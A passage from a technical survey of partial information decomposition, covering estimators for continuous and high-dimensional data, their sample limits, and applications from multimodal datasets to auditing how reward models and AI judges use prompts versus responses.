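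*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that another cone-based method can handle about 100 categories per variable. The method gave the correct atoms for the logical AND, OR and exclusive-or. It did much worse on artificial data made of long lists of numbers, which had to be grouped into categories first. In one dataset with 0.56 bits of synergy and nothing else, it found 0.14 bits of synergy and 0.07 bits of redundancy. The grouping is the likely cause, because a solver can only decompose the information that the categories preserve.

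## Estimation from continuous scores and text

A preference label has at most 1 bit of entropy, but a score has no such limit. If an evaluator is deterministic and its inputs and score are continuous, the mutual information between them is infinite. Someone who knows the inputs can calculate the score to any number of binary digits, and each digit is one more bit. Any finite result therefore depends on the auditor's decision to add noise, round the score or limit how well someone can predict it.

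### What an exact score measures

If a Gaussian score has variance v and the auditor adds independent Gaussian noise with variance n, the inputs carry

½ log₂(1 + v/n)

bits about the noisy score. This is 6.64 bits if the noise has 1% of the score's standard deviation, and 9.97 bits if it has 0.1%, although the evaluator is the same.

The noise also affects the split. If we remove the random variation between runs from the earlier judge, whose score is the sum of a prompt term and a response term, the prompt explains 2/7 of the variance and the response 5/7. On their own, they carry 0.243 and 0.904 bits about the score. In any version of PID with non-negative atoms, redundancy and both kinds of unique information cannot exceed these amounts, so the rest of the joint information, which is infinite, must be synergy, even though the judge never compares the response with the prompt.

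Real prompts and responses are finite strings, so their information is finite, but exact scores still cause a problem. Suppose an auditor pairs each of 20 prompts with each of 50 responses, and all 1,000 scores are different. Each score then identifies its prompt and response. It carries log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits, which BROJA divides into 4.32 bits unique to the prompt and 5.64 bits unique to the response, with no synergy. Any evaluator with 1,000 different scores gets this result, even if the prompt affects only the fifth decimal place. The additive judge, which has infinite synergy when we treat its score as a continuous variable, therefore has none when we treat it as a list of exact values.

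The computer's number format can also affect the estimate. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 128 values from 1 up to 2. The usual 32-bit format has about 8 million values in that range, so the same reward model could appear to provide up to 16 more bits of information.

An auditor who needs to decompose a score should decide in advance how large a difference matters, then round the score or add noise at that scale. This step isn't needed if the auditor decomposes a preference label instead.

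### How binning changes the atoms

Grouping scores into bins makes the information finite, but the result depends on the bin boundaries. The earlier reward model that adds 2 points for a science prompt and 1 point for a tidy layout gives scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. The table shows its atoms under BROJA for four ways of binning these scores.

| Bins | Redundancy | Unique to prompt | Unique to response | Synergy |
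|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0–1, 2–3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1–2, 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0–2, 3 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Splitting the scores at the median, a common default, removes all information about the response in this example. Merging the two middle scores creates one bit of synergy, just as giving each condition 1 point did earlier. If developers accept only responses above a certain score, that threshold is a sensible bin boundary. Otherwise, the auditor should report results for several groupings.

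Continuous sources also need bins. Liang and colleagues warn that with a fixed number of samples, the estimates diverge as the bins get narrower. They cite a rule that sets the number of bins to the cube root of the number of samples. This gives 10 bins for 1,000 judgements, close to the earlier limit of 11 categories for a sample of that size.

They also show that the atoms depend on how the auditor defines the sources. In their example, points on a plane come from two overlapping clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and the target is the cloud each point came from. When the sources are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, redundancy and synergy are highest if the clouds lie along the diagonal. When the sources are instead a line through the origin and the point's signed distance along that line, redundancy is zero, and the line has no unique information because it extends equally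 far towards both clouds. The total information is the same in both cases.

If an auditor describes a response by how many words it shares with the prompt, information that should count as synergy can appear as unique to the response, because that feature already compares the two texts.

### Nearest-neighbour estimates

Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins by using the distances between data points. The standard method for mutual information, by Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, starts from each judgement and finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, counting two judgements as close only if both their scores and their sources are close. It then counts how many judgements lie within that distance in score alone, n_T, and in the sources alone, n_S. With N judgements, the estimate is

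ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_T) + ψ(n_S)],

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. Dividing by 0.693 converts the result to bits.

For example, suppose each of 1,000 judgements has 50 neighbours in score and 50 in response. If score and response were independent, about 2.5 judgements would be close to a given judgement in both. If 4 are, the estimate is 0.52 bits.

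Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, extend this method to redundancy. Their measure uses the earlier statement "X is x, or Y is y", so a judgement now counts as a neighbour if its score is close and either its prompt or its response is close. For densities f, the redundancy at a single point is

log₂ [(f(t,x) + f(t,y)) / (f(t)(f(x) + f(y)))].

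The formula adds the density of the prompt to the density of the response, so the two need comparable scales. Measuring prompt length in characters instead of words would change the redundancy, even with unlimited data. Liardi and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that a statistical quantity not depend on how the data are represented. *A partial information decomposition for discrete and continuous variables* (2021) proves that a version of shared exclusions meeting this requirement exists, but Ehrlich and colleagues point out that the proof gives no usable formula. They consider a choice of scale unavoidable, because what counts as close differs between variables.

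They test the measure on Gaussian sources, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the target to keep the information finite. In the table, X is a feature of the response and Y is an independent feature of the prompt. All values are in bits.

| Score | Redundancy | Unique to response | Unique to prompt | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies X and ignores Y | 5.525 | 1.119 | −5.525 | 5.525 |
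| Adds X and Y | 0.353 | 0.147 | 0.147 | 6.497 |

The first score does not depend on the prompt. Any version of PID with non-negative atoms would assign all 6.644 bits to the response, but shared exclusions gives 5.525 bits of synergy. The discrete version has the same fault on a smaller scale, so the measure is a poor choice for this audit. In the second row, the synergy comes mostly from the low noise. Even with redundancy at its lower limit, the synergy would be 6.144 bits.

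The method's estimates approached the values in the table as the sample grew, though more slowly for the sum. An application to a simulated energy system used 100,000 data points for two sources. The researchers also found that replacing each source value with its rank changed each source's unique information in the sum from 0.147 to −0.147 bits, although the mutual informations stayed the same.

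*Partial information decomposition for mixed discrete and continuous random variables* (2024) uses nearest neighbours to estimate the decomposition when the target is discrete and the sources are continuous. An auditor with preference labels and numerical descriptions of texts has this kind of data. With a shuffled label, the auditor needs to estimate only two mutual informations, I(Q;L) and I(P,Q;L). Descriptions with hundreds of dimensions remain difficult because a point's nearest neighbour is often hardly closer than the other points.

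### Copulas and Gaussian models

BROJA is harder to estimate for continuous variables because it requires a search over joint distributions. In *Estimating the Unique Information of Continuous Variables*, Pakman, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues (2021) simplify the search by using ranks. A score higher than 80% of the others becomes 0.8, and they convert the sources the same way. The joint distribution of these ranks, called a *copula*, describes how the variables depend on each other but not their scales. They prove that BROJA's atoms depend only on the copula, so stretching the scores without changing their order doesn't affect the atoms.

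BROJA can vary only the relationship between prompt and response at each score. Pakman and colleagues describe this relationship with a Gaussian copula, which has a single parameter between −1 and 1. A small neural network sets the parameter for each score to minimize the unique information.

The true minimum may require a relationship that a Gaussian copula cannot represent, and the method minimises an upper bound instead of the quantity itself. Both problems tend to inflate the estimate of unique information. If the mutual information estimates are correct, any such excess makes redundancy and synergy too low by the same amount. The estimates are therefore conservative for an auditor who wants to show that an evaluator checks responses against prompts, but not for one who wants to show that it judges by the response alone.

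The estimates agreed closely with the exact answer for three Gaussian variables, where that answer is known. But the method as tested allows only one number for each source and one for the target, so each text would have to be reduced to a single number. In one of the demonstrations, the target is a fixed function of two continuous inputs, so the true total information is infinite, but the fitted copulas give a finite total.

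None of this is necessary if the variables are Gaussian and there is a single score, because BROJA then equals MMI. A judge that returns separate scores for accuracy and style requires more work. *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* handles this case by considering only Gaussian joint distributions, but it left open whether a non-Gaussian one might give a lower total. Its bias correction left large errors in later simulations.

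Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions*, prove that when the marginals BROJA fixes are Gaussian, its search for the distribution with the least total information can be limited to Gaussian distributions without changing the result. Among all distributions with the same means and covariances, the Gaussian one leaves the most uncertainty about the target once the sources are known. Replacing any candidate with its Gaussian counterpart therefore preserves the fixed marginals and never raises the total information.

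The Thin-PID algorithm treats the target as a signal that reaches two receivers, the prompt and the response, each with its own noise. The marginals determine how strongly each receives the signal, so the algorithm only has to find the noise correlation that minimizes the total information. Its errors were below 10⁻¹², compared with more than 10⁻⁸ for the earlier algorithm, and it ran over ten times faster when both sources had more than 100 dimensions. It replaces the earlier algorithm for Gaussian data but does not remove the bias from estimating covariances on a small sample.

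### Neural estimators

Liang and colleagues' BATCH estimator approximates BROJA for long lists of numbers, such as those representing texts or images. For each batch of examples (256 in their experiments), it builds a table with a row for each value of one source, a column for each value of the other, and a layer for each value of the target. A neural network fills in the table, and the method repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until they agree with two classifiers, each trained to predict the target from one source. Training adjusts the network to minimize the total information the two sources carry about the target in this table.

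Another classifier reads both sources and estimates the actual total information. If it is too weak, the synergy estimate is too low, but the other atoms are unaffected. With a shuffled preference label, a weak response-only classifier makes the synergy estimate too high, because the method counts the information it misses in the responses as synergy.

BATCH requires a target with a limited number of values, so it suits labels better than scores. For continuous targets, Zhao and colleagues offer Flow-PID, which uses *normalising flows*, neural networks that transform data reversibly and so lose no information. Flow-PID trains one flow for each source and one for the target, so that each source becomes approximately jointly Gaussian with the target, and then applies Thin-PID.

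To test this, the researchers generated Gaussian data with known atoms and distorted the data by taking cubes and cube roots. In the smallest test, with two dimensions per variable, Flow-PID recovered 71% of the true total and ranked the atoms correctly. Applying the Gaussian formula directly to the distorted data recovered 42% and ranked the wrong source as more informative. With 256 dimensions in each source, Flow-PID recovered only 48% of the total.

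They also used Liang and colleagues' artificial datasets, in which a yes-or-no label depends on only one kind of information. The table shows how many bits of the correct atom each method found. The binned solver is the cone-based method described earlier.

| Only atom in the data | Reference value | Binned solver | BATCH | Flow-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
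| Unique to one source | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Synergy | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The reference values are doubtful, so the fact that Flow-PID comes closest to them is not good evidence that it is the most accurate. Both papers calculate these values from the test accuracy of trained models, using the formula 1 + log₂(accuracy), which gives an upper bound on the information. A value of 0.56 corresponds to an accuracy of about 74%. If no model could do better, the true information would be between 0.17 bits, when every prediction is equally uncertain, and 0.48 bits, when some predictions are certain and the rest are pure guesses. The reference value is above this range.

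On the dataset with only synergy, Flow-PID attributed 71% of the total information to synergy, the binned solver 64% and BATCH 50%. All three wrongly counted the rest as redundancy or unique information. In an audit, this error would make an evaluator seem to neglect the prompt.

Flow-PID can also give impossible results for discrete targets. For yes-or-no questions about images, its atoms add up to 1.24 bits, although a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy. An auditor should always check the total against the target's entropy.

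The estimators differ in what they measure and in the data they accept:

| Estimator | Redundancy measure | Target | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Shared exclusions | Continuous | Continuous, few dimensions |
| Pakman and colleagues | BROJA | One number | One number each |
| Thin-PID | BROJA | Gaussian | Gaussian, many dimensions |
| BATCH | BROJA | Limited number of values | Many dimensions |
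| Flow-PID | BROJA | Continuous | Continuous, many dimensions |

Flow-PID extends BROJA to continuous targets, which BATCH cannot handle, but BATCH is still useful for labels. Two newer methods address other problems. *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives exact formulas for more than two Gaussian sources, but an audit with two sources does not need them. *DIPHINE* (2026) applies diffusion models to integrated information decomposition, a related framework that does not single out one variable as the target.

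### How much information a sample can prove

McAllester and Stratos (2020) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that no estimator can guarantee, for every possible distribution, a lower bound on mutual information that grows faster than the logarithm of the number of samples.

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator's score exactly copies some feature of the response, so the information between the score and the feature equals the feature's entropy. An auditor collects 1,000 responses and finds a different value of the feature in each. The feature might have billions of equally common values, or only a million. With a million values, 1,000 random draws contain no repeats 61% of the time. An auditor who concluded from a sample without repeats that there were more than log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits would therefore be wrong 61% of the time whenever the feature had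 a million values. Proving 40 bits this way would require about a million responses.

An estimate can still be correct above this limit, but only if it relies on an assumption about the distribution, such as that the variables are Gaussian. The limit matters for exact scores and for measuring how much a response reveals about its prompt, but not for preference labels, which never carry more than 1 bit.

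### Replacing text with embeddings

Most of these estimators require numerical input, so an auditor has to convert each text into measured features or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent the text. Either conversion may discard information the evaluator uses.

In the earlier example, the responses' opening words match the instruction ("be long" or "be short") 90% of the time in the observed pairing. One evaluator follows the prompt, and another follows the opening words without using the prompt. The table shows the results when the auditor's embedding records only some of the features.

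| Evaluator obeys | Embedding records | Observed: unique to responses | Observed: synergy | Crossed: unique to responses | Crossed: synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Length and opening | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 | 1 |
| The prompt | Length only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The prompt | Opening only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The opening words | Length and opening | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The opening words | Length only | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
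| The opening words | Opening only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the observed pairing, losing the opening words again turns response-unique information into synergy. In the crossed design, lost information can only become unexplained chance. This holds generally. When prompts are independent of responses,

S = I(P;L|Q) = I(P;L,Q).

The expression on the right is the information that the label and the responses together carry about the prompt, and removing details from the responses cannot increase it. A poor embedding can therefore hide synergy in a crossed design but cannot create it, except through estimation error.

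The auditor must also compute the response embedding without showing the language model the prompt. If the model reads the prompt first, its representation of the response will usually contain information about the prompt as well, which shrinks the synergy even in a crossed design.

An auditor who can run the evaluator under new prompts does not need embeddings for a preference label, because the earlier procedure uses choice probabilities and requires no description of the texts' content. Embeddings are needed when the auditor has only past judgements and few pairs appear more than once.

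### Usable information

Mutual information is defined for an observer who can find any pattern, however complicated. Encrypting a response does not reduce its mutual information with the score, although nobody without the key could use that information. In *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead measure how much information a chosen class of predictors, V, can extract.

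Let H_V(T|X) be the lowest average loss, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves when it predicts T from X. Let H_V(T|∅) be the lowest loss without any input. The *usable information* is

I_V(X→T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|X).

V-usable information equals mutual information if V, the class of allowed predictors, contains every possible predictor. If V is sufficiently limited, an auditor can estimate V-usable information reliably from a finite sample. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022) apply the idea to text. They train one copy of a language model with the input and another with an empty input, then compare the probabilities the two copies assign to the correct labels. They also calculate the difference for individual examples to find which are difficult for that kind of model.

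The result depends on the predictors as well as the evaluator. Suppose V contains only predictors that add a contribution from the request to one from the position of the longer response. For an evaluator that always picks the response of the requested length, the best such predictor does no better than chance, so the usable synergy is zero, although the true synergy is 1 bit.

The limits on redundancy can also contradict each other. Suppose a reward model gives a high score only to responses that end with a summary, which half of them do, and the predictors can read only the first 512 tokens. A 400-token response fits, so the response alone provides 1 bit of usable information about the score. Putting a 300-token prompt first cuts off the end of the response, so the two texts together provide none. The prompt alone also provides none, so redundancy can be at most zero. But synergy is non-negative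 only if redundancy is at least 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so no value satisfies both limits.

Allowing the predictors to ignore either input would solve this problem, because two inputs could then never be worse than one. The decomposition could still violate the requirement that redundancy stays the same when an added source determines one already included. Suppose a score depends only on the prompt, and every response repeats the prompt in a code that the predictors cannot read. The prompt has 1 bit of usable information about the score, and the response has none. Because the response determines the prompt, the requirement says redundancy should stay at 1 bit when the response is added, but redundancy cannot exceed the response's usable information, which is zero.

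The earlier limit on synergy, H(P|Q), fails for the same reason. It makes the true synergy zero in ordinary preference data, but a predictor that cannot work out the prompt from the responses may still do better when given the prompt. This usable synergy shows that the prompt makes the label easier to predict, but not that the evaluator read the prompt, since the evaluator might recognise clues in the responses that the predictor misses.

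### What a response-only probe can establish

A *probe* is a small model that an auditor trains to predict an evaluator's labels. A probe given only the responses is equivalent to the partial-input baselines in natural language inference, and its loss on new examples bounds two of the atoms.

No probe can have an average loss below H(L|Q), the uncertainty that remains once the responses are known. For a shuffled label without position bias, the response-unique information is 1 − H(L|Q), and the synergy is at most H(L|Q). If the probe's loss is 0.7 bits, then, apart from sampling error,

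U_Q ≥ 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 bits and S ≤ 0.7 bits.

In a crossed design, a probe loss clearly below 1 bit proves that the evaluator has preferences between responses that do not depend on the prompt. With the observed pairing, the probe may instead be using information about the prompt contained in the responses. A loss close to 1 bit is inconclusive in either design, because a stronger probe might achieve a lower loss.

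If the same pairs appear in training and testing under different prompts, the probe can memorise which response usually wins. This is legitimate for estimating I(Q;L), because I(Q;L) includes every preference predictable from the pair. If the probe can also predict preferences for pairs kept entirely out of training, this shows that the evaluator's preferences follow general features, such as length.

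Subtracting the loss of a probe trained on both the prompt and the responses from the loss of a response-only probe gives an unreliable estimate of synergy, because either loss may be too high. The half-obedient evaluator, which follows "be long" and chooses at random otherwise, has 0.311 bits of synergy. If the response-only probe learns nothing and the other probe is perfect, the estimate is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. If the response-only probe is perfect but the other can only add up separate contributions from the prompt and the responses, both losses are 0.811 bits and the estimate is zero. Running the evaluator itself in a crossed design avoids both errors.

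## Uses in machine learning

Researchers have applied PID to multimedia datasets, trained models, chains of reasoning and teams of AI agents, but apparently not yet to a reward model or an AI judge. An auditor can still learn from these applications how the method behaves on real systems and how much the results depend on the choice of redundancy measure.

### Datasets with several kinds of input

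Liang and colleagues built the BATCH estimator and their binned solver to study datasets that combine text, images, sound or other types of data. The two sources are different types of data, the target is the correct label, and the measure is BROJA. In video clips labelled for sarcasm, 0.37 of the 0.53 bits were synergy between text and sound, which makes sense if sarcasm is a mismatch between words and tone. In a set of hospital records, 0.17 of the 0.23 bits were unique to one type of data, and models that used a single type were mostly good enough.

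Neither finding depends much on the choice of measure, because the limits on redundancy restrict synergy to between 0.23 and 0.38 bits for the sarcasm clips and to at most 0.01 bits for the hospital records.

The choice of estimator matters more. For yes-or-no questions about photographs, the binned solver gave 4.92 bits of synergy and BATCH gave 0.16 bits. The binned solver's four atoms add up to 6.58 bits, though a yes-or-no answer has at most 1 bit of entropy. Synergy makes up 75% of the total for the binned solver and 33% for BATCH. Both methods rank the four atoms in the same order, and Liang and colleagues recommend using the estimates only for such comparisons.

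Nobody knows the true atoms of a real dataset, so the researchers asked three annotators to rate examples from 0 to 5 for each kind of information. They rescaled the ratings to match the estimated total, so the ratings could test only the proportions. The ratings and the estimates had the same largest atom in four of six datasets. Annotators mostly agreed with one another, with agreement scores of 0.68 to 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But for humour and sarcasm, agreement about which information was unique to language and which was synergistic was slightly below zero. Human ratings may therefore be a poor reference for an audit, which also depends on separating unique from synergistic information.

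Liang and colleagues also decomposed the predictions of ten types of model, which is closer to an audit because the target is the model's output. When they removed one input, the drop in performance had a correlation of 0.8 with that input's unique information. Where the unique information was 0.05 bits or less, the drop had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and only 0.01 with redundancy. This is expected from the definitions, since a model can replace redundant information from the other input but not synergistic information.

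Their last test used the atoms to choose a model. For each new dataset, they found the synthetic dataset with the most similar atoms and recommended the three models that had done best on it. On six real datasets, this achieved 95% to 100% of the best model's performance. But three models picked at random from the ten would include the best one 30% of the time, and several other models might be nearly as good, so the result needs a comparison with random selection.

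### Vision-language models

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) is the study closest to an audit of an evaluator. Xiu and colleagues tested 26 models that read an image and a question, using four multiple-choice benchmarks. The sources were embeddings of the image and the text, and the target was the model's own choice of answer. They estimated BROJA's atoms with BATCH, and used the correct answers only to measure accuracy afterwards.

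Synergy correlated with accuracy at about 0.75 on two benchmarks, one for general visual reasoning and one that tests whether models report objects that are not in the picture. The correlations were 0.36 and 0.43 on the other two, where models relied more on knowledge from language. Models with more synergy also lost more accuracy when the researchers removed the image, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on the first two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on the others.

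The same study also followed LLaVA-1.5 through its training. Synergy stayed low while the model learned to align image and text embeddings, and rose once it was trained on instructions about images. An auditor could track synergy in a reward model the same way to see whether and when it starts to use the prompt.

The choice of measure has little effect on these results. Redundancy and the image's unique information were both consistently small, so the image alone carried little information about the answer. This limits how far the measures can disagree. The limit is stricter for a shuffled preference label, because the prompt alone carries no information about it.

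Xiu and colleagues measured what each input provides alone by replacing the other input's embeddings with random noise of the same average and spread, which they acknowledge is only an approximation. This is the weak point. Suppose a judge picks the longer response under every real prompt but chooses at random when the prompt is noise. The method would assign no information to the responses alone and count the whole bit as synergy, even though the judge ignores what prompts ask for. One of the study's safeguards makes this error more likely, because it replaces a model's choice with equal odds when the model gives the listed answers too little total probability. An auditor can avoid the problem by swapping in other real prompts instead of noise.

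### Words in an image prompt

*DiffusionPID* (Dewan, Zawar and colleagues, 2024) applies PID to Stable Diffusion 2.1, a model that generates images from text by gradually removing noise. The sources are two words or phrases in the prompt, and the target is the image or a single pixel. The paper estimates a word's information about the image from how much the word changes the noise the model predicts.

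They measure redundancy with Finn and Lizier's formula, which here is the smaller of the two words' surprises minus the smaller of the surprises that remain once the image is known. Each word's surprise comes from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, so redundancy depends on how common the words are. Suppose a common word has a surprise of 10 bits and provides 2 bits about a pixel, while a rare word has a surprise of 15 bits and provides 3. The remaining surprises are 8 and 12 bits, so redundancy is 10 − 8 = 2 bits, which is all the information the common word provides, even if the two words are unrelated. If the rare word also had a surprise of 10 bits, redundancy would be 3 bits, and the common word would have −1 bit of unique information.

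In their main experiments, Dewan and colleagues paired 188 occupations with words for gender and ethnicity, and rescaled redundancy to run from 0 to 1. "Plumber" had a redundancy of 0.605 with "male" and 0.038 with "female", while "babysitter" had 0.240 with "male" and 0.531 with "female". They conclude that the model has learned gender stereotypes. The pattern is plausible, but the results can only be compared with familiar stereotypes, which cannot confirm that the information is redundant rather than unique or synergistic. The method is also unsuitable for preference labels, as the earlier comparison of toy evaluators showed for Finn and Lizier's measure.

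### Steps in a chain of reasoning

Language models often write long, repetitive chains of reasoning. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use PID to find the repetitive steps. The sources are the current step and all the steps before it, and the target is the final answer. A single chain gives only one data point, so another language model rewrites the problem and its solution up to 50 times, changing only the numbers. The method, called SLIDER, groups the embeddings of each source and of the answer into 10 clusters and calculates the BROJA atoms with Liang and colleagues' binned solver.

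It labels a step repetitive if

R − η × max(U, S) > 0,

where U is the current step's unique information and η is a weight of at least 1. For a test on PRMBench, a benchmark with labels for redundant steps, the researchers did not use zero as the cutoff but fitted a threshold for each method to separate labelled examples. The index then classified 61.9% of steps correctly. Comparing embeddings directly was correct for 51.6%, and an older measure of information gain for 48.4%. The index is therefore an improvement, but still wrong on more than a third of steps.

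One likely reason is the small sample. Lorenz and colleagues' rule requires more than 4,000 samples for 10 clusters per source and 10 for the answer, but SLIDER uses about 50 per problem on this benchmark. The classification can also depend on arbitrary settings when the cutoff is zero. In a worked example, one step has redundancy of 0.628 bits, unique information of 0.382 bits and synergy of 0.152 bits. With η at 1.25, its index is 0.15, so it counts as repetitive. With 20 clusters instead of 10, the index is −0.01 and the step no longer counts as repetitive. Changing the redundancy measure could shift the index more, since the lower limit on redundancy gives −0.19 with 10 clusters.

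Halder and colleagues also report correlations of 0.73 to 0.95 between the number of repetitive steps and the length of the reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some correlation is inevitable because longer reasoning usually has more steps. A model fine-tuned on less repetitive solutions wrote shorter ones with similar accuracy, which is a better sign of usefulness.

In one of their simplest examples, the two steps calculate 3x and 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. The steps have high synergy because the answer requires both. That makes sense for reasoning, but it would mislead in an evaluator's score, as with the earlier additive judge.

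### Teams of agents

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the group's numbers had to add up to a hidden sum. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. The sources were two agents' current guesses, measured relative to an equal share of the hidden sum, and the target variable was the pair of guesses they made next. Riedl sorted the guesses into two bins and applied Williams and Beer's measure to smoothed frequencies, with MMI as a check. Synergy was significantly higher than in shuffled data, whether or not the agents were given personalities or told to think about what the others might do.

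The amount of synergy found depends heavily on the choice of measure. Suppose two independent agents each repeat their last guess. If high and low guesses are equally common, this is the two-bit copy. Williams and Beer's measure gives 1 bit of synergy between the agents, and BROJA gives none. MMI also gives 1 bit, so it doesn't help as a check. The equations imply that each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so a measure that overestimates redundancy also overestimates synergy. This contradicts Riedl's description of MMI as conservative about synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy.

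Another, more useful check by Riedl shifts the agents' guesses in time, which preserves each agent's habits but breaks any coordination between agents. Two agents that only repeat themselves would have the same false synergy in the shifted data, so comparing the original and shifted results would show that the synergy is false.

A separate test checked whether the group's total error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do. Only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although the combined evidence from all groups was highly significant. An auditor usually wants to judge one particular evaluator, so evidence that appears only when many are pooled is of limited use.

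*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applies a related decomposition to pairs of components inside language models and finds the most synergy in the middle layers. Disabling the synergistic components damaged performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. Riedl and Rosas (2026) report in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that this work also uses MMI, and they conclude that no redundancy measure is best for every purpose. The effect of disabling components is better evidence than the atoms alone because it does not depend on MMI being the right measure.

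Under one proposal, a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about the outcome. Synergy alone is weak evidence of emergence, however. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) studied people working with AI, taking the human and the AI as sources and the correctness of their final answer as the target. Synergy under the BROJA measure was positive overall and on questions of medium and high difficulty. But the study also found that the human and AI contributions simply add on the log-odds scale, and it notes that positive synergy is expected in that case.

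### Fairness, misleading clues and neurons

Dutta, Hamman and colleagues have used PID since 2020 to study discrimination by algorithms, including cases where some features may legitimately affect a decision. For example, the target could be an applicant's gender, and the sources could be a hiring decision and an exam result. Suppose half of each gender pass the exam, and a model hires only the women who pass and the men who fail. It hires equal shares of men and women, so the decision alone carries no information about gender. But the decision and the exam result together reveal gender completely, which gives 1 bit of synergy. A shuffled preference label can hide an evaluator's use of the prompt in the same way.

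Halder and colleagues also cite their own earlier work on spurious associations in datasets. In a collection of animal photographs, the sources could be the animal and the background, with the species as the target. If the background has much unique information about the species, a model could learn to rely on it. Unique information is a property of the data, like the success of a partial-input baseline, and does not show what any particular model uses.

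Wibral, Makkeh, Ehrlich and colleagues use PID to train as well as analyse networks. In their infomorphic networks, the sources are a neuron's ordinary input and a signal about its context, such as the correct label, and the target is the neuron's output. Each neuron adjusts its connections to increase a chosen combination of atoms. To learn a classification, for instance, it can increase the redundancy, so that its output reflects what the input and the label have in common. The method uses the shared-exclusions measure because it is differentiable. The same group has also studied the complexity of neural representations by treating a layer's neurons as sources and measuring how many of them an observer must read together to identify the class of an image. In small image classifiers, this number fell from layer to layer and over the course of training.

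A developer might likewise try to train a reward model to have more synergy. But synergy does not measure whether the model's choices are right, so the training would still need human preferences.

### Information theory in reward models and judges

No published work appears to use PID to split a reward model's or AI judge's output between the prompt and the response. In the closest work, Mao and colleagues use mutual information to separate out a prompt-free part of the reward. This separation has a direct counterpart in the PID atoms of a shuffled label. Other audits of language models already use PID. For example, *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies it to unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model.

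Some reward models use information theory for other purposes. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is based on the *information bottleneck*. It trains the model's internal representation to keep information that predicts human preferences and discard other information about the text. This is meant to stop the model from relying on irrelevant features, but InfoRM treats the prompt and the response as one input, so it does not measure how much each contributes. It could even discard the prompt, which adds almost no information about the preference in ordinary data.

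Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, come closer to PID. Their reward model returns five scores, for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. It calculates them from two summaries of its internal vectors, the vectors at the end of the response (E) and the average over the response's tokens (M). By the chain rule, adding M to E increases the information about the target scores Y by

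I(Y;M|E).

In PID terms, this is the unique information of M plus the synergy of M and E, and Wang and colleagues do not separate the two. Separating them would not answer the audit's question, because the model has already read the prompt when it computes both vectors, so neither represents the response alone. Their experiments measure the benefit in accuracy instead of bits. Without M, average accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 66.0% to 65.3% for the smaller model and from 68.1% to 67.7% for the larger one.

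*Opening LLM Judges* (2026) examines the internal activations of 64 AI judges. A judge can give the wrong verdict even when a small probe can recover the right preference from its activations. The paper does not establish whether the judge uses that information. An audit should decompose the verdict itself, because a probe might find information about the prompt that does not affect the verdict.

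### What carries over to an audit

The main applications differ in their measures and in how the researchers checked the results:

| Work | Sources | Target | Redundancy measure | Estimator | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Two kinds of input | Label or prediction | BROJA | Binned solver, BATCH | Synthetic data, human ratings |
| Xiu and colleagues | Image and question | Model's choice | BROJA | BATCH | Removing the image |
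| Dewan and colleagues | Two words | Generated image | Finn and Lizier | Predicted noise, BERT | Familiar stereotypes |
| Halder and colleagues | Earlier steps and current step | Final answer | BROJA | Binned solver | Labelled repetitions |
| Riedl | Two agents' guesses | Their next guesses | Williams and Beer, MMI | Smoothed frequencies | Shuffled data |

Of these checks, only those on synthetic data can use atoms whose true values are known. The others test whether an atom predicts something else, such as a loss of accuracy, which it can do even if its value in bits is wrong.

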